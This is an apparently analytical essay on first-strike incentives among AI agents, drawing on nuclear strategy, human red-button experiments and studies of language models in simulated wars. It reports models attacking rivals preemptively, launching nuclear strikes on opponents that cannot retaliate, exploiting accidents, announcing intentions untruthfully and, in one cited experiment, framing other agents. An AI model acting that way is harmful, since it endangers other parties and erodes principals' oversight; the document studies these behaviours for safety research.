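
Hidden copies create a different problem, because they deter a rival only if it knows they exist. Kent and his colleagues found that cheating on an arms treaty could make a first strike less likely, though they decided not to emphasise this. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could hope to destroy them all. Wohlstetter similarly argued, against commentators who took comfort in uncertainty, that an attacker who knows his own missiles isn't deterred by the defender's ignorance of them.

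A rival that knows about a hidden reserve but not its size may assume the worst and build up its own forces. Two agents can't easily agree to limit their copies if neither can count the other's. A neutral auditor could perhaps confirm that a reserve exists and is below some limit without revealing where it is, but an attacker would have a good reason to break into the auditor's systems.

### Shields that protect the attacker

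Protecting only one side can make war more likely, because it also weakens the other side's retaliation. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models two players who fight in every period after the first attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, protecting only one of them always makes peace harder to keep.

If the players are slightly unsure, the shield has two opposing effects. Its owner has less to fear from waiting, so it has less reason to strike preemptively. But the owner would also suffer less in the long fight that followed its own attack, which makes attacking more attractive.

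These invented numbers show both effects. Lasting peace is again worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The shield saves its owner 1 in the period of a surprise attack and reduces the attacker's gain by 0.5. In the second column, it also saves the owner 0.25 in all other periods of fighting.

| | No shield | Shield works throughout the fight | Shield works only against surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
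| Owner's loss from attacking a peaceful rival (V − F) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Rival's loss from doing the same | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Owner's saving from striking when the rival strikes (W − S) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rival's saving from doing the same | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With slight doubt | Peace is possible | War | Peace is possible |

The middle column fails the last section's test for unequal agents, since 0.25 × 3 is less than 0.75 × 1.5. Its shield is four times as useful against a surprise attack as in any later period, but savings of 0.25 a period add up to 2.25 over a long fight, which removes most of the owner's reason not to start one. Those later savings count for more when the players are more patient, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel expect one-sided shields to be destabilising in most cases.

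In the RAND report *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) similarly found that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally weaken first-strike stability. They also found that a small defence might stop accidental launches or attacks by third countries without weakening it.

Backups can protect aggressors as well as victims, depending on who controls them. An agent that can restore itself at any time can attack first and survive the retaliation. If an administrator controls the backups and restores only agents that did not attack first, the backups help victims without helping aggressors, much as a defensive alliance would. This works only if the administrator can tell who attacked first.

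### Would an agent wait until it was certain?

A pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum essay by A. Nobody argues that a very capable AI would attack a rival only when it had "absolute certainty". The AI would first find every backup of its rival, then destroy them all within seconds, using hacked robots or drones against offline copies, and people would blame the loss on a malfunction.

If agents did wait until they were certain of success, they would rarely attack each other. To be 95% sure of destroying 50 independent copies, an attacker needs about a 99.9% chance against each one. Finding them all would mean breaking into many systems, and each intrusion could alert the rival. Drones smashing servers would also be hard to pass off as a malfunction. The essay concedes that hidden copies could survive and says the winner would then have to keep suppressing them, which would be a long fight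 rather than a perfect strike.

But an agent can have good reason to attack without being certain of success. An imperfect attack that stops a rival for an hour may be enough to win whatever is in dispute. Wohlstetter pointed out that a government may also attack because not attacking looks even riskier, for example if it faces defeat elsewhere or expects to be attacked. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of destroying its rival today and would have a 60% chance next month if it survived, but there is a 60% chance that a stronger rival will destroy it before then. Waiting gives it only a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance of success, so it does better to attack today.

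The same question arises for governments that expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. Mitre warns in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might make a "splendid first cyber strike" possible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move forces at random and disconnect its systems. His argument is weaker for attacks on software, since an attacker can often rehearse on its own copy of the same program.

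In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a disarming strike can cause a war even if it is impossible, because a government that believes its rival will soon be able to launch one may attack to prevent it. An agent could make the same mistake about a neighbour, so it helps if agents can see that their own backups would survive.

Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that analysts paid too much attention to weapons. He described how a leader might decide to launch a nuclear attack, in most cases more from desperation than calculation. A leader might conclude that war was inevitable, or that going first was the only chance of survival, however small. Davis's remedy was to keep reminding leaders that going first wouldn't save their country either. The reminder for AI agents can be more hopeful, because an agent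 whose principal can restore it later doesn't need to treat the current fight as its only chance.

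## Experiments in which people and AI agents can strike first

The last two sections explained when a frightened party would do better to attack. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people actually attack out of fear by giving players money and a way to destroy each other's money, but nothing to gain from using it. Researchers have also let AI agents strike first, but in most of their games an attacker has something to gain.

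### A red button

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) put pairs of strangers in front of computer screens with a red button. Each player started with 1,500 yen and could press the button at any time within 60 seconds. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and the chance to press. Nobody could earn money by pressing, but a player might press out of fear that the other would, or out of spite.

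Almost half of the players pressed. In another version, only one player in each pair had a working button. That player had nothing to fear, and only 1 of 26 pressed. With so few players, the true rate could be several times higher, but not close to half. Most of the attacks in the two-button game therefore came from fear of an attack that hardly anyone would have made without being afraid.

The fear was well founded. If both players press and each is equally likely to be faster, each gets 950 yen on average. By the formula in the section on striking first, pressing is then the better choice for anyone who thinks the other is more than 18% likely to press, and nearly half of players pressed. The other player was quite likely to attack out of fear, even though, as Simunovic writes in her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, players had no reason to expect the other to want to attack.

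Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, ran the game again with 176 students, who started with 1,000 yen (about $9) and would lose only 500 if attacked. Pressing still cost 100 yen, so it now made sense only for players who thought the chance of an attack was above 33%. This time 19.3% pressed, and at that rate pressing left a player about 40 yen worse off on average than waiting. People attacked less when they had less to lose from being attacked, as the theory predicts, although these were different students with half as long to decide.

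The results also count against the most pessimistic version of the theory. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that peace can survive slight doubts only if a player loses more by attacking a peaceful rival than they save by striking when the rival strikes. In these experiments, attacking a peaceful player lost 100 yen, while pressing when the other player pressed saved 450 yen in 2013 and 200 in 2017. By that test, nearly everyone should have pressed both times, but more than half held back in 2013 and four fifths did in 2017. Players may have reasoned only a step or two about what the other thought they would do, or they may have trusted strangers more than the model allows.

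Mifune and colleagues also grouped the players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, since even trivial groupings often make people favour their own side. Players pressed exactly as often against their own group as against the other. Men pressed 30% of the time and women 5%.

### Longer games and bigger weapons

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings, earned much less afterwards and could never hit back. Four versions of the game separated the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and attacks were much less common when the players trusted each other. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) write in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear could lead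 as many as 80% of players to strike.

Abbink, Dong and Huang then added an arms race. They had 228 students in Australia play in pairs for 13 rounds, earning between A$1.70 and A$3.40 a round. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could buy a "rocket" for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50 and worked only for the player with more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike destroyed them both. A victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of later earnings. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket or struck.

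| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 26 | 27% |

When players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as one player was ahead. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear, so not all the strikes were made out of fear.

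Hiding the rockets made a strike risky, because the other player might have just as many. This agrees with Kent's finding that hidden weapons can make a first strike less likely. Players still spent about as much on rockets as before. Of the three strikes that happened, one was a mistake by the player's own account, the kind of accident Schelling worried about.

Unequal strength may calm both sides only when the lead is too large to lose quickly, which could explain why a half-rocket head start did not seem to calm them. In that version, 15 of the 21 strikes came when only half a rocket separated the players, so the weaker could overtake the stronger with one purchase. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, though they also had more time to build one.

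In the version with trade, the players could split A$7 in each round if they agreed how to divide it. Otherwise each kept only its own earnings for that round, and a strike ended the trading. The strike rate fell from 70% to 27%, which gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's proposal to make peace between humans and AIs more valuable through many small trades.

### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

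In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) designed a game in which a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and later a share of another 10. Only the declining player can start a fight, so that player has no attack to fear. Each side pays 5 tokens to fight, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning at first but only 30% by the second offer.

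Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The most the rising player can give away at the start is 10 tokens, and once it is the stronger side it has no reason to give any more. In theory, the declining player should always fight immediately. Abbink and colleagues tried this game and six variations on it with 470 students in Nanjing, each of whom played 20 rounds:

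| Version | Value of fighting at once | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first chance of winning is 70% | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can bind itself to its second offer | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat beforehand | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays every round | 11 | War | 37.4% |
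| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 71.8% |

The results change with the value of fighting in the direction the theory predicts, but far less sharply. Declining players in the basic game often settled for 10 tokens now and nothing later. This gave each side a certain 10 tokens, which looks fair, while fighting carried a one in five chance of losing 5. Even so, 46.8% of those offered all 10 tokens fought.

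Declining players were right to distrust rising players, who offered less than half a token on average when they reached the second stage of the basic game. Rising players could announce their offer in advance, but this did not affect whether declining players fought. Making the announcement binding helped only somewhat, partly because rising players promised less than 11 tokens in total in 42% of cases. An AI agent that gains the power to make binding promises could also waste it by promising too little.

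### Why history looks calmer than the laboratory

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. If fear of attack affected governments as it did players with a red button, there should have been far more such wars.

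One reason for the difference is that the button immediately ended a player's ability to respond, and no state could do that to another. Governments can also talk, and the rest of the world may blame whoever attacks first. Reiter's count is therefore good evidence against the idea that fear alone regularly drives states to war, but weaker evidence about agents, which may be able to disarm one another with a single command.

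The count also leaves out crises that ended peacefully. Three preemptive wars would be alarming if both sides had expected an attack in only six crises, but reassuring if there had been hundreds of such crises. Fearon and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* both point out that first-strike advantages too small to start a war by themselves can still contribute to wars that aren't counted as preemptive. One of the three preemptive wars was the First World War, so such wars can be disastrous even if they are rare.

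### AI agents that can attack

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight agents running the same model each led a fictional nation for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The agents tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. They sometimes gave deterrence and striking first as reasons for their actions. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The results also don't separate escalation driven by fear from escalation driven by ambition, because some of the nations had instructions to change the world order.

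*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, two agents running the same model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking an idle rival is best, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacks is worst. Chupilkin told the agents that the number of periods was unknown, though no game could run longer than ten.

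He then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten periods, or letting them post messages. Each of the four models played each version 20 times, which made 320 games. These are the shares that ended in war:

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
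| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding an agent or telling agents when the game would end made war more common in every model whose war rate wasn't already 100%. Letting agents exchange messages made war rarer or left it at zero. But the choice of model mattered at least as much. Two Sonnet agents never went to war when they didn't know when the game would end, but always did when they knew. This fits the argument, from the section on Hobbes, that a known last round undermines cooperation in every earlier one. Gemini wrote out this argument in full before attacking.

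Most wars started in the first period. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars did. Even when the agents knew that there would be ten periods, 60 of the 80 wars started in the first and only one in the last. Attacks were often mutual. Both agents attacked in 27 of the 52 basic wars, and with three agents, all three attacked together in 33 of 65 wars. In the version with messages, however, 27 of the 34 wars had a single attacker.

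As Chupilkin describes the game, agents could read each other's messages only from the next period onwards. But 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages started in the first period, and the whole drop in the war rate came from that period too, so reassurance from the rival can't have caused it. Perhaps the mention of messages in the prompt was enough to make the models expect cooperation.

Messages may still have mattered once a game was under way. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. In another, a GPT-5 agent answered a peaceful proposal with "I'm attacking now."

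### What the agents said about their reasons

Chupilkin had the agents write down their reasoning and sorted the entries by theme. In the basic game, agents argued in 50.8% of entries for cooperating because the game might last a long time, and in 27.9% for attacking as a precaution. With three agents, the share of entries arguing for a precautionary attack rose to 34.4%. When the agents knew when the game would end, they reasoned backwards from the last period in 27.3% of entries, compared with 1.2% in the basic game. Letting agents send messages raised the share of entries about trust and signalling from 5.1% to 14.0%.

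These shares make the agents look more peaceful than they were. A two-agent game that lasted all ten periods contributed twenty entries, while a game that ended in the first period contributed two. The entries therefore come mostly from games in which nobody attacked.

We also can't tell from the agents' stated reasons whether they attacked out of fear or greed, because the game rewards both. Chupilkin calls it a security dilemma, but he ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so even an agent certain of its rival's good intentions would have had a reason to strike. One GPT-5 agent in a three-agent game gave both motives, saying that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid its worst if anyone attacked.

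The prompt is also ambiguous about whether agents collect a reward in every peaceful period or only once, when the game ends. Sonnet assumed a reward in every peaceful period, which gives an agent a much stronger reason to keep the peace than a single reward would. Some of the difference between models may come from how they interpreted the rules.

### How much the setting changes

The bare description of Chupilkin's game probably made the agents more aggressive. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models on 1,535 situations told as stories, such as one in which two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against itself. When the researchers removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish action about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the stories also made most models more selfish.

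When given the stories without numbers, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% in the Stag Hunt and 77% in Chicken. The Stag Hunt is the most interesting of these for studying fear, because an agent gains nothing by defecting against a cooperative partner. An agent that defects anyway most likely doubts that its partner will cooperate.

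| Model | Best joint outcome in Prisoner's Dilemma | Best joint outcome in Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as theory predicts for a selfish player that trusts others to be sensible, since it let its partner down mostly when it gained by doing so. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus fairly often resisted the temptation to do this, but they were less willing to rely on a partner that had no reason to betray them. Their behavior looks more like caution than greed. However, the safe choice in these stories is usually something like declining to join a shared safety measure, which is very different from attacking anyone.

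Six of the models also played with help such as messages, payments, contracts or a trusted mediator. The mediator, who privately recommended an action to each side, raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, more than messages, payments or contracts did. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. The deterrence model predicts the same behavior from rivals that expect a concession.

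### Attacking a rival that can't hit back

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether models recommend attacking an opponent that can't retaliate. A model advises Alpha in the last round of a board game against Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees a win. The model makes a single decision, whereas Kenneth Payne simulated long nuclear crises. Alpha is losing in one scenario, level in another and sure to win anyway in a third. Touchent tells the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran nine models 30 times on each scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

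In the scenario where Alpha would win anyway, four models (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Japanese prompts lowered Sonnet's rate to zero and Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 13%, but the first four models still launched at least 87% of the time.

The language Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs, up from the original 40%. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. An instruction that has nothing to do with war can therefore change the outcome as much as the strategic situation does.

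In the English runs where Alpha would win anyway, Sonnet also launched less often when it used moral words. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs with such words and in 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent notes that this doesn't show that the moral words caused the restraint.

None of these launches can be a response to an expected attack, because Beta could do nothing. They show that several models will destroy a helpless rival in a game when the prompt asks them to win. Only 1 of the 26 people who faced a partner without a button attacked, but the comparison is biased against the models because those people had to pay to attack and nobody had told them to win.

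### How to isolate fear

Chupilkin's agents always faced a rival that could attack them, while Touchent's never did. A researcher could measure the effect of fear by testing the same models in both situations, with payoffs that make attacking a peaceful rival a loss, as in the red-button game. If a model attacked in 30% of runs when its rival could strike and in 5% when it couldn't, fear would account for most of its attacks on rivals that could strike.

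The researcher could also program the rival and tell the agent how likely the rival is to attack. With the original payoffs from the section on striking first, an agent that maximizes its expected payoff should start to strike when that chance passes one third. An agent that strikes at 10% is reacting more strongly to the risk than the payoffs justify. If an agent still holds back at 90%, it probably has some rule against attacking first, and the researcher could then test whether its rivals expect it to follow that rule.

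An experiment could test Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument directly by giving each agent a slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. If thorough reasoning about the other side's doubts leads agents to attack, models should attack more often when they have more time to think. None of the experiments above tests this.

Because wording has such large effects, a test of whether agents strike first would need more than a written game. Two agents could share a machine, with separate jobs that don't conflict and administrator rights that let either lock the other out. The researcher would leave any mention of games or winning out of their instructions. The researcher could then change one log entry so that the other agent seems to be preparing a lockout, and compare what the agents do with and without the change. Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server was similar,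 but their tasks conflicted.

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, and they may attack at different rates, since older and newer models differed in Anthropic's experiment.

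## Machine speed and standing authority to retaliate

An agent attacked at night may notice within a second, but its principal may not read the alert until morning. If the attack will be over by then, the principal has to decide beforehand whether the agent may retaliate without asking. Strategists call this permission predelegation. Rivals may attack an agent that lacks it because they expect no retaliation, but an agent that has it can start a war by mistake.

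### How long it takes to ask

Suppose that an agent needs one second to notice an attack and one second to hit back. Its principal needs five minutes to see a message and ten more to decide. Whether the agent can retaliate then depends on how quickly the attack disables it:

| Time the attack takes | Agent must ask first | Agent has standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Can retaliate | Can retaliate |
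| Five minutes | Disabled before the answer comes | Can retaliate |
| Half a second | Disabled before the answer comes | Disabled before it can act |

Standing permission therefore matters only for attacks that take between about two seconds and 15 minutes. The victim has time to ask for permission during a slower attack. During a faster one, it can't use permission it already has, so any retaliation has to come later from a surviving copy or from the principal.

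This window gets wider as agents speed up. If agents became ten times faster, an attack that used to take an hour would take six minutes, but the principal would still need 15 minutes to approve a response. More attacks would be over before approval came.

An attacker can also cut communication between an agent and its principal, which may be easier than disabling the agent. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe war games played by military officers, officials and academics. During a tense crisis, many of the players who could exploit a flaw in a rival's nuclear command systems did so.

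### How nuclear powers dealt with it

In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower began to approve in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence, and on 22 May 1957 he authorised wider instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the orders that followed. Top commanders could use nuclear weapons if, for example, a nuclear attack on the United States had begun and they couldn't reach the president, but only until they could reach him.

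Eisenhower worried that a commander might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", so he kept tightening the wording of the orders and planned to let only six or seven commanders read them. Even so, the orders mostly didn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad, so a commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a sudden tank invasion.

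The orders had other safeguards. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, for the Strategic Air Command, covered the case where approved procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required commanders to tell bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. An agent can similarly restore a login it has suspended, but it can't restore a rival's files if it has destroyed the only copy.

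The public learned of these orders only in the early 1980s. Permission to retaliate, like a backup, doesn't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

Launch on warning goes further, because it means firing before the enemy's missiles land. It has been part of American strategy since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Satellites that could detect missile launches had made it more practical earlier that decade, but other documents from the Archive show that some officials already feared false warnings. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and didn't pass it on to his superiors.

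Predelegation gives an agent standing permission to decide to retaliate. The agent could wait until it has lost something, or it could launch on warning, which means acting at the first sign of an attack. If the warning is false, the agent has launched a first strike, and its victim will have good reason to hit back.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it used sensors for radiation, ground movement and air pressure to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and its link to the leadership had failed, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. The nuclear analyst Blair (2014) attributes the system to a political culture of central control, in which letting generals decide was unthinkable. The Soviets also adopted launch on warning.

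Perimeter required both an explosion and silence from the leadership. An agent could follow a similar rule and retaliate only if an attack had already done damage and it couldn't reach its principal. But Soviet officers would have had little doubt about who had attacked them. An agent with hundreds of possible attackers could easily blame the wrong one, especially if the real attacker framed another agent, as some agents did in Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server.

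### Machines that react to machines

In the "flash crash" of 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars within 15 minutes and then recovered. An essay by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes part of the fall to high-speed trading programs reacting to one another. Programs can contribute to such a fall without any of them being hostile or broken.

The essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states have agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the other side's network. The defending agent learns that striking at the attacker protects its own network better than doing nothing. Each then gives the other more reason to be aggressive. Unlike a fall in share prices, the damage might not reverse itself.

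*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models how a limited fight can turn into a catastrophe that neither side chose. The longer the fight lasts, the more chances there are for an accident. In the model, an ordinary fight ends at a rate of α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the overall pace. A catastrophic accident happens at rate *n*. The chance that the fight ends in catastrophe is therefore

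*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

Suppose that α and *n* are both 1. If the two sides are equal, *p* is 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8%, because the fight ends sooner.

Speeding up the accidents and the fighting by the same factor leaves the chance of catastrophe between equals at 20%, much as a uniform speedup doesn't change the result of Richardson's test. Standing permission to retaliate could raise that chance. Schram lists automated launch decisions among the things that raise *n*, and if standing permission doubled *n* without shortening the fight, the chance would rise to 33%.

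The model also implies that a side that fears accidents may attack harder to end the fight quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. A disarming strike is usually the quickest way for agents to end a fight, so fear of accidental escalation could make such strikes more attractive.

### Whether automatic threats are more convincing

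A rival may count on a person losing their nerve, so in theory a threat is more believable if a machine will carry it out automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with 800 people in Britain in 2023. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that a computer would launch automatically.

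On average, participants thought a nuclear launch was 12.3 percentage points more likely if the computer was in charge than if Putin was. With the computer in charge, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. But participants were also over 13 points more worried that Russia would launch by mistake.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the study, reports less consistent results across samples. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on whether people would defy the threat was no longer statistically significant. A sample of 117 British members of parliament put the chance of a launch at about 39% whether or not the threat was automatic, but their support for defying it was about nine points lower when it was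 automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The surveys also show that making threats has a drawback. In the first survey, an explicit nuclear threat made people more willing to give way than a vague warning did, but it also made them see Russia as more dangerous and want more defence spending. The deterrence model would predict the first effect and the spiral model the second. Russia was the aggressor in this scenario, so an automatic threat can help an aggressor keep what it has conquered as well as protect a victim.

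The survey respondents gave opinions about an imaginary crisis involving a computer that follows a fixed rule. An AI agent with permission to retaliate can still assess the evidence and hold back, as Petrov did. This makes it safer than the computer in the survey but makes its threat less certain, so a principal can't fully have both caution and certainty.

### One mistake in a million pair-years

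Suppose 1,000 agents all have standing permission to retaliate. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If wrongful retaliation happens on average once per million years in each pair, it would happen about every two years somewhere among the 1,000 agents. With 10,000 agents there are nearly 50 million pairs, and it would happen about 50 times a year.

No single principal has much reason to worry about this. With 1,000 agents, each would wrongly retaliate about once in 2,000 years and be the target of a wrongful retaliation about as often. Suppose that an attack costs its victim $1 million and that standing permission lowers an agent's risk of being attacked from 10 in 10,000 a year to 6 in 10,000. Permission then saves the agent's principal an average of $400 a year. If a wrongful retaliation costs the principal $400,000 in legal bills and lost business, the expected cost is $200 a year,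 so the principal grants permission.

But if every principal does the same, each also faces a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of losing $1 million to another agent's mistake, an expected loss of $500 a year. Everyone ends up $300 a year worse off on average than if nobody had granted permission. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though every agent would retaliate only if it thought it was under attack.

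Making principals pay for their agents' mistakes would solve this particular problem, because the expected cost of granting permission would rise from $200 to $700, more than the $400 it saves. To make them pay, a court would have to find out whose agent did the damage and on whose authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing technical protocols can identify an agent but can't establish who is legally responsible for it.

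The average also hides how mistakes might cluster. If many agents run the same software, one faulty update could set off a hundred false alarms in one afternoon after decades with none. One strike can also alarm bystanders. If each of the 998 other agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of wrongly retaliating against someone when it sees a strike, each strike causes half of another on average, so a single strike leads to about two in total, counting the first. With 10,000 agents and the same chance of error, each strike causes about five more, and the fighting spreads until the agents run out of targets or someone stops them.

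### What review, delay and graded responses change

The simplest precaution is to make agents ask a person before they retaliate. If the 1,000 agents do this and reviewers catch nine out of ten wrongful requests, the average gap between wrongful retaliations grows from two years to 20. If the reviewers get tired and catch only half, the gap is four years.

Reviewers can become less careful even if they have little to do. If there are 20 real attacks a year and one false one every two years, a reviewer sees 40 justified requests for each mistaken one. Someone who approves everything without reading it will be right about 98% of the time. As the agents become more accurate, their reviewers also get less practice at disagreeing with them. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss the tendency to trust machines too much, known as automation bias, and worry that the next person in Petrov's position may believe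 the computer.

Sending reviewers every alarm, including doubtful ones, creates the opposite problem. If each pair of agents raises a false alarm once in 1,000 years, 1,000 agents produce about 500 a year, which one person can manage. But 10,000 agents produce about 137 a day, which would take nearly 23 hours to review at ten minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene as one of the dangers of interacting agents. Alarms are also likely to come in bursts, so reviewers will be busiest when a mistake would spread furthest.

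A "human in the loop" can therefore mean very little, because the term covers both a person with ten seconds to approve an agent's request and one with a day to investigate it. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, a step that War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls modest but valuable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* accepts the principle but warns that nobody has agreed on what it means or how to hold anyone accountable.

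Delay can help more than review. Suppose that half of the remaining false alarms clear up during each minute of waiting, because a log updates or a connection comes back. After ten minutes, only about one in 1,000 is left, and wrongful retaliation happens about once every 2,000 years instead of once every two years. But if 5% of false alarms never clear up by themselves, it happens about once every 39 years. Waiting longer would hardly reduce that rate, so the agent needs another way to check those alarms, such as asking another agent what it saw.

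An agent that must wait ten minutes before retaliating may not survive that long. Its principal could keep the delay but authorize a stored copy to respond if the agent disappears.

Graded responses reduce the harm from mistakes. An agent might first block its rival's connections for a few minutes, then suspend its login, and only then try to destroy anything. If people or agents catch nine out of ten mistakes before each further step, only 1 in 100 reaches the last step, or about one every 200 years in this example. The early steps also give a wrongly accused agent the chance to object. But a rival that knows the sequence can plan to do all its damage while the responses are still mild. And if the accused agent mistakes the block for the start of an attack, it may begin its own series of responses.

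### Accidents and deadlines in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how agents behave when they can climb such a ladder. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. In each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

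The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Some models tried to benefit from them. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and saw that as an opportunity.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the simulation, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 got there twice, each time because an accident escalated a somewhat less extreme action it had chosen. It had described one of those actions as "controlled" and "strictly limited". If the simulation had let the model check that the action about to happen was the one it had chosen, neither accident would have led to all-out war. A delay before irreversible actions would give real agents a chance to make that check.

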